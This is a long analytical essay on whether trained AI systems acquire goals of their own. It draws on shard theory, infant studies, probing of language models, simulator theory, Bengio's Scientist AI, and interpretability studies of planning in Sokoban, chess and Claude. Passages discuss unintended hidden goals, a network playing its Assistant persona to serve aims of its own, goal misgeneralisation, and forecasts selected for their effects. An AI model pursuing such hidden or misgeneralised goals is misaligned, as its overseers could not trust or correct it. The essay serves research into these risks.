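Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, by contrast, holds that reward gives people many drives, or "shards", each active only in some situations, and that these drives are their values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time these thoughts become a drive that influences decisions in situations involving friends.

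Turner illustrates this with a parent who claims to love a child unconditionally. If the parent hears of a machine that could turn their brain into Napoleon's, they may realise that their love is active only in some states of mind. Turner would say that the parent now describes their values more accurately, not that the values have changed. In large networks the drives could be quite intelligent. The reference entry *Shard Theory* suggests that they might negotiate with each other, which could explain why people sometimes act against their better judgement.

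In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist uses the term "wrapper-mind" for the opposite design, a general problem-solver that works entirely for one fixed goal. nostalgebraist points out that people can come to love things they didn't know about before, that they can revise their values as they do their beliefs, and that they can use the same abilities for many different subgoals. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether a capable system needs a fixed goal in charge of everything.

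Ruthenis argues that training can be varied enough to make a goal-pursuing system necessary. A network that learns to go to the corner where the cheese usually is will fail when the cheese is somewhere else. Any collection of drives will similarly fail to produce the rewarded outcome in some environment, and training will then correct it. Over enough environments, he argues, only a network that represents and pursues the rewarded outcome can keep doing well. Other goals would sometimes interfere with this pursuit, so training would weaken them.

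Critics reply that a system with a different goal could do just as well in training if it understood what was expected of it, so success in training doesn't determine the goal. Gradient descent would also have nothing to correct in a set of drives that succeeds in every training environment. Critics also suspect that the argument is circular, because no result could count against it if every competent network that fails to pursue the rewarded outcome is taken as evidence that training wasn't varied enough.

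Ruthenis then turned to memory, arguing that in a sufficiently varied environment a network couldn't store every heuristic it needed and would need some way to generate new ones. His main critic agreed but doubted that the generator had to have its own goal or control the drives. A drive could use it temporarily, as someone who misses a friend might plan a trip and then return to ordinary habits. Environmental variety therefore explains why a system would need general planning, but not why one goal would always direct that planning.

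The dispute is partly about degree. Ruthenis accepts that humans aren't wrapper-minds, though they can act like them for a time. He answers the objection that constant planning would be too slow by saying that a planner can decide to make coffee and leave the muscle movements to habit. Shard theorists could describe a person in much the same way. A commenter on *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* expected a more agentic shard to take control eventually, then noted that a published list of the theory's assumptions already includes this prediction. The two sides still disagree about how soon that would happen and whether the shard that took control would have a single, fixed goal.

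Under nostalgebraist's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that even AIs without fixed goals might build successors that have them, because such successors would use resources most efficiently. His prediction is about what AIs would choose to build, so it could be true even if training never produced a wrapper-mind. Turner replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had observed a trained system with one goal active in all situations. Another commenter thought that a civilisation of human-like AIs that bargained with each other might end up acting as if it had a single goal that none of its members had. Physics has a similar pair of descriptions. One can calculate a ball's path moment by moment with Newton's laws, or find the path that minimises a quantity called action, even though the ball doesn't compare paths.

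Ngo has proposed that many drives could become more unified through what he calls value systematisation. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as scientists replace several separate laws with one general law. Someone who values keeping promises, telling the truth and helping neighbours might decide that all three matter because they make people's lives go better. The broader value is easier to apply to new situations and can settle conflicts between the old ones.

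However, following the broader value might mean breaking a promise, and the person may prefer to keep the promise and live with a less tidy set of values. A scientist facing such a conflict can check the theory against observations, but the person can't use observations to decide which value to give up. Ngo's account makes it plausible that reflective systems become more systematic, but it doesn't establish how far they will go, and it starts from a system that already has values.

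### Counting possible goals

Some writers argue that a trained system will probably have a goal its developers didn't intend, because many goals would lead to good behaviour in training and only a few of those are intended. In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise at all. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label 20 new pictures in more than a million ways, only one of which is completely right. Networks often do well on new pictures anyway, because their inductive bias makes some solutions far more likely than others.

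In reply, defenders of counting can weight each solution by how easily training reaches it. That avoids the absurd conclusion about cats and dogs, but makes the result depend on the weights. If the four planners in the earlier comparison all behaved identically in training and were equally easy to reach, there would be a 75% chance that the trained system had one of the three unintended goals. If the intended goal were much easier to reach than the others, that chance could be close to zero.

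Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training fills from a list of candidates. They think a network learns ways of behaving, and that a "goal" is at most a summary of them. Whether or not they are right, the counting argument can't support the structure claim, because it assumes the slot exists and addresses which goal would fill it.

### Agency without a single agent

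Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that very advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services, such as translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about the world, but its task would be to turn one text into another, and there would be little to gain from giving it preferences about the future. Developing new AI systems could itself be a service, so progress wouldn't depend on a single general agent.

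A related proposal divides agency into four parts that different systems can supply: goals, understanding of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. For example, a patient brings a goal to a doctor, the doctor supplies the diagnosis and the plan, and the patient carries out the plan. Software could connect AI components in the same way, with one storing a written goal and another making plans for whatever goal it receives. Planning for a goal doesn't require having that goal, since people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it.

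The combined system may be an agent even if none of its components is. It may also be hard to train a very good general planner without giving it aims that distort its plans. Passing all the relevant information between components also takes effort, so a single system may work better. These are reasons to expect some pressure toward unified agents, though nobody has shown how strong it is. If the components are easy to keep apart, agency is a weaker cluster in Boyd's sense than it looks in animals, where one body normally contains all of them.

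Companies may build unified agents anyway, because customers want to hand over whole jobs and the first company to automate a valuable job may gain a large lead. This commercial pressure has no bearing on whether agency is natural, just as the large number of pugs that breeders have produced isn't evidence that flat faces help dogs survive. Pressure from the task does bear on it, because it would act on any learner that had to succeed at the same task. So does pressure from the learning method, which would act whatever the developers wanted.

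In practice these pressures overlap. A company that wants to sell an assistant that can run a month-long project will probably train it on long projects, and that training will reward sticking to a goal. Networks trained only on short, unrelated tasks would be a better test, because if they developed goals that lasted from one task to the next, neither customer demand nor task length could explain it.

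## Do learning systems form concepts of agents and goals, and does that make them agents?

Training can easily point a planner at an outcome only if the system can already represent that outcome. The representation claim therefore matters to the structure claim, and it is easier to test. Psychologists have studied for decades how infants come to see other people as pursuing goals, and researchers have more recently tested neural networks on versions of the same experiments.

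### What infants expect of a reaching hand

Infants can't answer questions, so experimenters time how long an infant looks at an event. They repeat the event until the infant loses interest, then change something. A longer look suggests that the infant noticed the change and found it surprising.

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a person repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left with a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys, and the hand either went to the ball in its new place or followed its old path and grasped the bear. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the bear, even though the arm moved as before. Five-month-olds showed a weaker form of this pattern. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds did not show the pattern. Nine-month-olds seem to remember a person's reach by its goal.

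In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), Gergely Csibra doubts that this is enough to show a concept of a goal, because an infant might just link the hand with the ball without thinking that the hand moves in order to get it. A second experiment tested whether infants see a movement as a way to reach a goal. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues first reported it in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), and a later study included younger infants. Infants watched a cartoon ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the ball either jumped as before or rolled straight across. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times. This pattern did not appear in a control version, where the obstacle stood behind the ball from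 the start and the jump had never been necessary.

Twelve-month-olds can also work out a goal that they never see achieved. In another cartoon, a big ball chases a small one. The small ball escapes through a gap too narrow for the big ball, which takes a detour. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour.

Csibra explains these results by a "teleological stance", in which an observer assumes that an action is an efficient way to reach an end state in the physical surroundings. An observer who knows two of the three (the action, the surroundings and the end state) can then work out the third. This doesn't require any idea of beliefs or desires, so an infant or a machine could have a concept of a goal without a concept of a mind.

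### Is the concept learned or innate?

One account holds that infants learn about goals from their own actions. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, look equally long at both endings of Woodward's experiment. But if they first wear "sticky mittens", whose Velcro lets them pick up toys, they come to expect a person to keep reaching for the same object, which suggests that they learn the concept through practice.

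*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) suggests a different explanation. In Woodward's version, the person reaches for one object in one place, so the goal could be the object or the place. Older infants assume it is the object, but three-month-olds may have no reason to. Woo and colleagues therefore gave three-month-olds evidence that distinguished the two possibilities. The table shows average looking times, in seconds, for groups of 20 to 24 infants.

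| What the person had done before | Reach for a different object | Reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reached for one object in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reached for one object in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reached to one place for two objects | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Reached to one place for two objects, then moved to a new seat | 9.3 | 15.0 |

Infants who had seen one object in two places were surprised by a new object, and infants who had seen two objects in one place were surprised by a new place. The new seat in the last experiment meant that every test reach followed an unfamiliar path, so the infants weren't just remembering a movement. In a further experiment the hand fell passively on the object, and infants formed no such expectation. (The times in the first row are longer partly because only that experiment took place in a laboratory. The others ran over video calls.)

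This is good evidence against the idea that infants have to reach before they can see a reach as having a goal. Woo and colleagues also object that this idea doesn't explain how infants come to understand their own goals. The mittens may teach something narrower, such as that touching a thing can make it move. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review, describes infants who could detect simple causation after training with the mittens but couldn't do so in new situations.

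The experiments suggest that infants very early expect a reach to have some goal, and learn from evidence what the goal is. They don't show that the concept is innate, because a three-month-old has already watched adults reach for bottles and blankets many hundreds of times. Csibra argues for something innate on other grounds. If infants abstracted the idea of a goal from long experience with people, they should apply it to people first and to cartoon balls later, but they seem to apply it readily to both.

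An innate expectation would only partly support the representation claim. It would mean that the concept was useful enough to evolve, which fits the view that "goal" is a category worth having. But infants would then be a poor example of a general learner forming the concept from data because, unlike a network that starts from random weights, they would have inherited part of it.

### Networks that watch shapes

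*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns the infant experiments into short films of plain shapes moving around a grid. Each episode has eight scenes that establish how a shape behaves, followed by two alternative endings, one of which should surprise anyone who has understood the shape's goal. A network is scored as correct if its largest prediction error is higher for the surprising ending than for the other, so guessing would score 50%.

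Three networks were trained on thousands of background films and then tested. On the task based on Woodward's experiment, they scored 26%, 48% and 48%. The two that scored 48%, about chance, mostly predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third did worse than chance because it had learned that the shape goes to a particular place. Yet the training films had included thousands of shapes that kept choosing the same object wherever it was. All three scored about 99% on one test of whether they expected a shape to take the shortest route to an object. But two of them had little or no ability to tell when a shape's earlier wandering made an efficient route less certain.

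Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, then showed the films to 11-month-olds. The infants passed the object test, though the result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and passed the efficiency test more clearly. On the other four tasks, which covered things like tools and blocked objects, the researchers found no significant difference between the endings. The networks also passed the efficiency test, so the contrast usually drawn between infants and these networks rests on one task out of six, the object test.

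Stojnić and colleagues also measured how closely each network's pattern of surprise matched the infants'. A hypothetical observer that is never surprised matched the infants better (an error of 0.14) than any of the networks did (0.30 to 0.49). The comparison favors that observer, though, because the infants showed little consistent surprise on most of the tasks.

Later systems did better. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, a network that represents the things in a scene and their relations as a graph. It improved on the best previous results on three of the benchmark's five tasks, by up to 48.9%. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead started from a model of how minds work. Success with such a model shows that the concept is useful for the task,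 but not that a learner would find it unaided. Progress by learning alone has been uneven. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites 2024 work in which neural networks still had trouble attributing goals.

These are all small networks trained only on simple films, whereas the representation claim concerns capable learners. The results do show that a learner doesn't automatically acquire the concept of a goal from data full of goal-directed behaviour. In much of the training, the rule "it goes to the nearer thing" was good enough, so the networks didn't need to learn anything more.

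### Reading beliefs out of language models

Language models learn from much richer data, and researchers can look for the concepts inside them with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a weighted sum of that activity is enough to predict the fact, the network encodes it in an accessible form.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested two open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on stories in which a character may hold a false belief. In a well-known example, a barista fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Unless the barista saw the swap, she still thinks the jug contains oat milk. Probes could recover both what was true in the story and what the character believed from the models' activity.

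Because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does, Zhu and colleagues also changed the activity along the directions that the probes had found. The models' answers about what characters believed or would do changed considerably, so the models were using something related to those beliefs. But a direction that improves answers to one type of question may track how such stories are worded. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024) found that probes worked better on larger and fine-tuned models, but also that small changes to the prompt affected how well the probes worked, which shouldn't happen much if the models have a robust concept of belief.

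*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) examines the mechanism a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses to track beliefs in stories where two characters each change the state of an object. The model attaches a kind of tag to each character, object and state, based on the order in which they appear. When asked what a character believes, the model uses the tags to look up the state that goes with that character and object. If the story says that one character could see the other, the model adds another tag connecting them and uses it to update its representation of the observer's beliefs.

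This elegant bookkeeping would be enough for the detective reader to keep track of who saw the nephew leave, but it may be all the system does to track beliefs. The method works for short stories with two characters, and it may not extend to guessing what someone believes from a hesitation or a lie. The experiments also test only beliefs, while the representation claim needs goals as well. We can predict what the barista will pour from her belief about the milk only if we also assume that she wants to give the customer what he ordered.

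Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of item 33 on Yudkowsky's list, where he says that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts. At least some of the activity in language models corresponds to "what this character believes" closely enough for people to find it and change it. Most of the activity remains unexplained, so he could be right about the rest.

### Do different models arrive at the same concepts?

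If agents are a natural abstraction, separate learners should represent them in similar ways. No study described here tests this for agents in particular, but several compare networks' representations in general.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures, listed each picture's nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model, and counted the overlap. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The paper suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer ways to solve them all, and that larger networks are more likely to find the same simple solution. But the highest agreement was about 0.16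 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether that is strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues found a closer match among models of text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Two models normally produce unrelated lists for the same text, because each model's axes are arbitrary. Their method learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's by lining up the overall shapes of the two sets of points, without seeing any text embedded by both models. For some pairs of models, the converted embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. That would be impossible if the models organised meanings in unrelated ways.

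In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that common scores of similarity between networks' representations rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, though networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours. A natural abstraction might need only that weaker agreement, since a concept groups similar things together without fixing the distances between groups.

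### The concept was already in the text

A bigger problem with nearly all the evidence from language models is that people wrote the training text, so it already contains their concept of an agent. Even grammar reflects the concept, since the subject of "the clerk opened the door" is the person who acted. A model can learn the concept from text whether or not agents are a real category, just as it can learn the concept of a witch although witches don't exist. Agreement between two language models about agents is therefore little independent evidence that the category is real, since both learned from human writing.

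Pictures only partly avoid this, because people decide what to photograph and write the captions. The films of shapes avoid it better because they include no human language, and the early networks didn't find the concept there. But even those networks had some human ideas built in. Their design followed an earlier network, ToMnet, which summarises each character's past behaviour in a separate set of numbers, so the researchers had in effect built in the assumption that there would be characters.

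The confound matters to anyone trying to show that any strong learner would find the concept "agent" useful. For that purpose, a modest result from a network trained on recordings of animals would be better evidence than a very accurate probe of a language model. A company worried about what its model represents can ignore the confound, because the model has the concept wherever it came from.

### Predicting an author

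Even if language models have good concepts of agents and goals, it doesn't follow that they have goals. A reader of detective novels can understand a murderer's goals without having them. But unlike a reader, a language model also writes the next line, and how it represents a character can determine what that line is.

Jacob Andreas makes this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A document comes from someone with beliefs and aims, and a model that can work out something about that person will predict the document better. Andreas claims that models sometimes do this, and that the inferred beliefs and aims then influence the text they produce, much as a person's own beliefs and aims influence what the person writes. Formally, if *a* stands for a possible author, the model's prediction is a weighted average over authors:

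*P*(next | text) = Σ *P*(*a* | text) × *P*(next | *a*, text)

Suppose half of a company's staff believe that the mail room is upstairs and half believe that it's on the ground floor. The first group mention the lift in 80% of their emails about parcels, and the second group in 20%. A model given an unfinished email about a parcel that mentions the lift should assign an 80% probability to its author being in the first group. If the first group then write "upstairs" 90% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, the model should assign "upstairs" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%.

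A model could also get 73% from a single learned association between "lift" and "upstairs", without representing any author. Representing an author becomes useful when many clues, such as the spelling, the tone and a mention of the stairs, each help predict many later words. Combining the clues into an estimate of who is writing then takes fewer associations than connecting each clue to each word.

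This supports a limited kind of agency. When a model continues an email from someone determined to get a refund, it may argue for the refund quite skilfully. But the aim belongs to the author it is predicting, and would change with a different email. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such models "simulators", arguing that the characters they produce may have goals while the system itself has none, just as the laws of physics have no goals.

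Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds defend a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They consider a game of twenty questions in which the model has to think of an object. A person would choose one and stick to it, but a model may give answers that suit many objects and name one only at the end. If the user then regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. So the model was never committed to one object, and the same could be true of its apparent goals. The example is weaker evidence about models that write out private reasoning before they answer, because they can choose an object in that reasoning and keep to it.

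Commercial models are also trained further after they learn to predict text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) proposes that the first stage teaches a network to produce many characters, and the second selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formula, further training shifts nearly all the weight onto a narrow range of authors. If that's right, the Assistant's aims could be fairly stable across conversations, whereas those of simulated characters usually aren't. We could then predict the system by asking what the Assistant would do, and the structure claim would be true of that character.

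Anthropic leaves open how complete this account is. On one view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program. On the other, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant because doing so serves those aims. It is hard to tell from ordinary conversations which view is right, because both predict a helpful assistant nearly all the time. The difference matters for the argument from a simple core, because prediction itself produced a goal only on the second view. On the first, the goal came from people, through the text they wrote and the character that developers chose.

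### Does strong imitation need an inner intelligence?

In item 32 of the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky argues that words reveal only the surface of human thought and that no dataset contains the rest. A system trained only to imitate words would therefore copy an "impoverished" part of what people do. To become really powerful, it would have to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", and he says it would then no longer be working by imitating human thought.

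The first half of this is convincing. A chess commentary gives the move and a sentence about it, but leaves out nearly all of the player's thinking. To predict the next move reliably, a network has to find some method of choosing good moves, which need not be the player's. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Someone who reports the result of an experiment only has to read it off the instrument, while a model that predicts the report has to work out what the instrument would show. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky uses this difference to argue that human ability does not limit what the training task demands.

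The argument's weak point is the ambiguous phrase "inner intelligences". It could mean an ability to infer, from what someone writes, what they know, want and will do next, which strong prediction probably does need. It could also mean something that chooses actions to bring about results, which prediction doesn't obviously need. In Yudkowsky's view of the core, understanding the world and steering it share most of their machinery. That view would support moving from the first meaning to the second, but item 32 doesn't argue for the link.

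Learning to predict may make a system somewhat goal-directed, because hard predictions involve choices about what to work out first and when to stop. A network that has to predict the end of a long proof may do better if it sets itself intermediate questions and drops the unhelpful ones, which means choosing steps by their results. But those results lie inside the computation, and a system such as a chess program can manage its own calculations well without pursuing any result outside them. To acquire a goal in the world, the network would have to start choosing its outputs by their results, as well as its internal steps.

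### A predictor meant to have no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to learn about agents without becoming one. One part of the system would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as something to imitate. If the text includes a swindler's letters, a language model may learn to write like a swindler, while the Scientist AI should learn that such people exist and what they tend to do.

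So this design is fully compatible with the representation claim. The system could have a better theory of human goals than any person and still only answer questions. Bengio and colleagues also argue that its training leaves little room for a hidden goal, because there is one correct probability given the data and the question. A system that always gives that probability cannot choose an answer for its effects. Real training only approximates the correct probabilities, though, and the argument is weakest where the approximation is wrong.

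A learning system could acquire a goal if its predictions affect the events they predict. Suppose a system forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and everyone reads the forecast. If it announces 50%, half of such banks have a run. If it announces 99%, the panic makes a run 99% likely. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second leaves much less uncertainty (about 0.08 bits instead of 1), so training that scores forecasts by how well they matched events would favour it. Training would then have selected the system's answers for their effects on the world, which would make it an agent in the sense used here, even if nobody had given it a goal. Training it only on records of the past prevents this, because its answers can't change the records. Asking it what would happen if nobody saw the forecast also prevents this, but nobody can check such answers against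 events.

As with the planner that Ngo described to Yudkowsky, people could turn a predictor into an agent without changing anything inside it. Suppose a predictor estimates how likely the parcel is to reach the mail room through each door the parcel robot might choose, and gives 70% for the left door and 90% for the right. A program of a few lines can pick the door with the higher estimate, carry out the move and run the predictor again. The combination pursues a goal, and most of its competence comes from the predictor. The Scientist AI is therefore safe only as long as nobody builds that loop, or something monitors those who do. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI itself as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

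### From the concept to the goal

A concept of a goal could turn into a goal by several routes, each of which requires something the concept doesn't supply. The route through simulated characters requires that the system's representation of a character's aims control its outputs, and that one character persist. The experiments that altered models' answers about beliefs are some evidence for the first condition, though they concern answers about a character, not actions on the character's behalf. The second condition depends mostly on developers. Yudkowsky's route requires the machinery that predicts people to include a planner whose choices extend to the outside world and whose aims aren't just those of the people it predicts. None of the probing studies here tested for such a planner. The route through self-fulfilling forecasts requires training on events that the system's own outputs can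 influence. Most systems that learn by acting are trained this way, but a network that learns only from fixed text is not.

Some philosophers would require more than this. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) hold that an agent's actions must always depend on its abilities, its surroundings, and what it has individually learned and achieved over time, and must change all three in turn. If a cat pushes mugs off tables, for example, its own history explains why that particular cat does it. The paper concludes that the language models of the time were not agents, but that a model with lasting memory and tools for acting could become one.

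Developers have since built many systems of that kind, so the condition excludes fewer products than it did. The supporting argument that language models aren't agents because they sometimes make things up also looks weak, since people misremember and confabulate and are still agents. The emphasis on history is more useful. A model that begins every conversation from the same weights can represent many people's goals but have no past in which to acquire a goal of its own. A memory that carries over between conversations makes it possible for an aim to last, but whether one does depends on how the system uses the memory.

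## Do trained systems plan and pursue goals of their own?

To show that a system has an aim of its own, researchers have to find the aim, or at least the planning that serves it. This is easiest in a small network that plays a game, because researchers know what a plan in the game would consist of. They can search the network's activity for a plan, then change that plan and see whether the network's moves change too.

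### A planner that nobody programmed

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull, so one push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

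Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the worker would next enter the square and the direction in which the worker would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the worker stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still computing them.

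The researchers then tested whether the network used these routes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. Each probe had learned a direction in the network's activity for each of its answers. They added the direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate turn where the long route began. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the network then solved the level by the long route.

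| What the researchers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's route, directions from the probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Worker's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, directions from the probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that the stored plan predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the worker sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. This gave the network extra time to compute, and training had rewarded the habit.

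Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network forms its plan. Part of its memory consists of maps of the board, each representing one direction of movement. A high value at a square on the "right" map for boxes means that a box on that square will go right. Small filters extend the planned routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. If two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

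When the researchers erased what the 59 route maps had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 maps lowered it by only 10.5%. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened its filters by a factor of 1.4.

No table of memorised moves could do that, so this network is much more like the parcel robot that plans than the one that uses a table. It is also good evidence for one step in Yudkowsky's argument, since training produced a short general procedure where a list of responses would have been enormous. But the designers had made that procedure easy to find by building a network that applies the same filters to every square and runs them repeatedly before each move. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but say it is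 still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The experiments also reveal more about the plan than about the goal. In the levels with two routes, the network took a longer route but still put every box on a target. Neither team identified a stored goal that could be swapped for another, as the room in the planning robot's memory could be. The preference for boxes on targets seems to be built into filters that respond to targets. Of the three parts that Altair and colleagues look for in an agent, the network has a planning module and part of a world model, but there is little evidence that it represents values separately.

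### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It still plays strongly with a single pass through its 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

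In each puzzle the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will end should affect its choice of first move. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered board. They then copied its activity at a single square into a run on the original board. Copying the activity from the square where the second move would end reduced the odds of the right first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ended, the most influential of the other squares reduced the odds enough to turn 50% into about 37%.

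They also found one component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could read the player's later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the look-ahead extends up to seven moves and covers several lines of play, but varies greatly between positions.

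A network's look-ahead procedure doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same network would choose at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers found the winning move and the last layers replaced it, even though the look-ahead was working normally. Of these abandoned solutions, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network kept, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Shifting the network's activity away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

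The network also rates positions, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the abandoned move above the one after the move it played. So one part of the network evaluated the outcomes correctly, but a heuristic determined the move. This is the opposite of Ruthenis's account of training, in which planning ends up overriding the heuristics.

Leela's network trains on games in which a search program picks the moves, and it learns to predict how much of the search went to each move. It therefore acquired look-ahead by predicting the choices of a program that looks ahead. This supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting intelligent behaviour can require similar machinery inside the predictor. However, the network's look-ahead is limited to chess, and its purpose came from the search program.

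### The right skills and the wrong target

Some game-playing networks keep their skills in a new situation but use them to reach something other than what their developers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard example. In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin without retraining the network, the player still ran skilfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

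They found something similar in a maze. In training, the goal was a yellow line, so "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earned the same reward. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a line of a different colour, the player tended to prefer the gem. Reaching an object shows little by itself, though. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that even a player that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so it measured which object a player preferred separately from how capable the player was.

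These results show that reward does not determine what a system will aim for. They are weaker evidence that the system aims for anything, because the CoinRun player's mistake can be explained without finding a planner in its network. "Run right and dodge whatever is in the way" describes the player about as briefly as "it wants to reach the end of the level", so the comparison that Orseau and colleagues proposed would not strongly favor either description.

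More varied training largely fixes the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that a player trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in it, as Ruthenis's argument from variety predicts. But this was an easy case, because the researchers already knew which two targets the player might confuse and could separate them by moving the coin. A developer who doesn't know what a model has confused with the intended goal can't deliberately vary it in training.

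### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, produces one token at a time, but researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that it sometimes plans the last word of a line of poetry before starting the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, such insertions determined the last word in 70% of cases. But the researchers found a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

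Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning as having an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead even though it doesn't plan.

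Researchers tested open models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters did this reliably. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the representation of the later word was influencing the choice of the earlier one.

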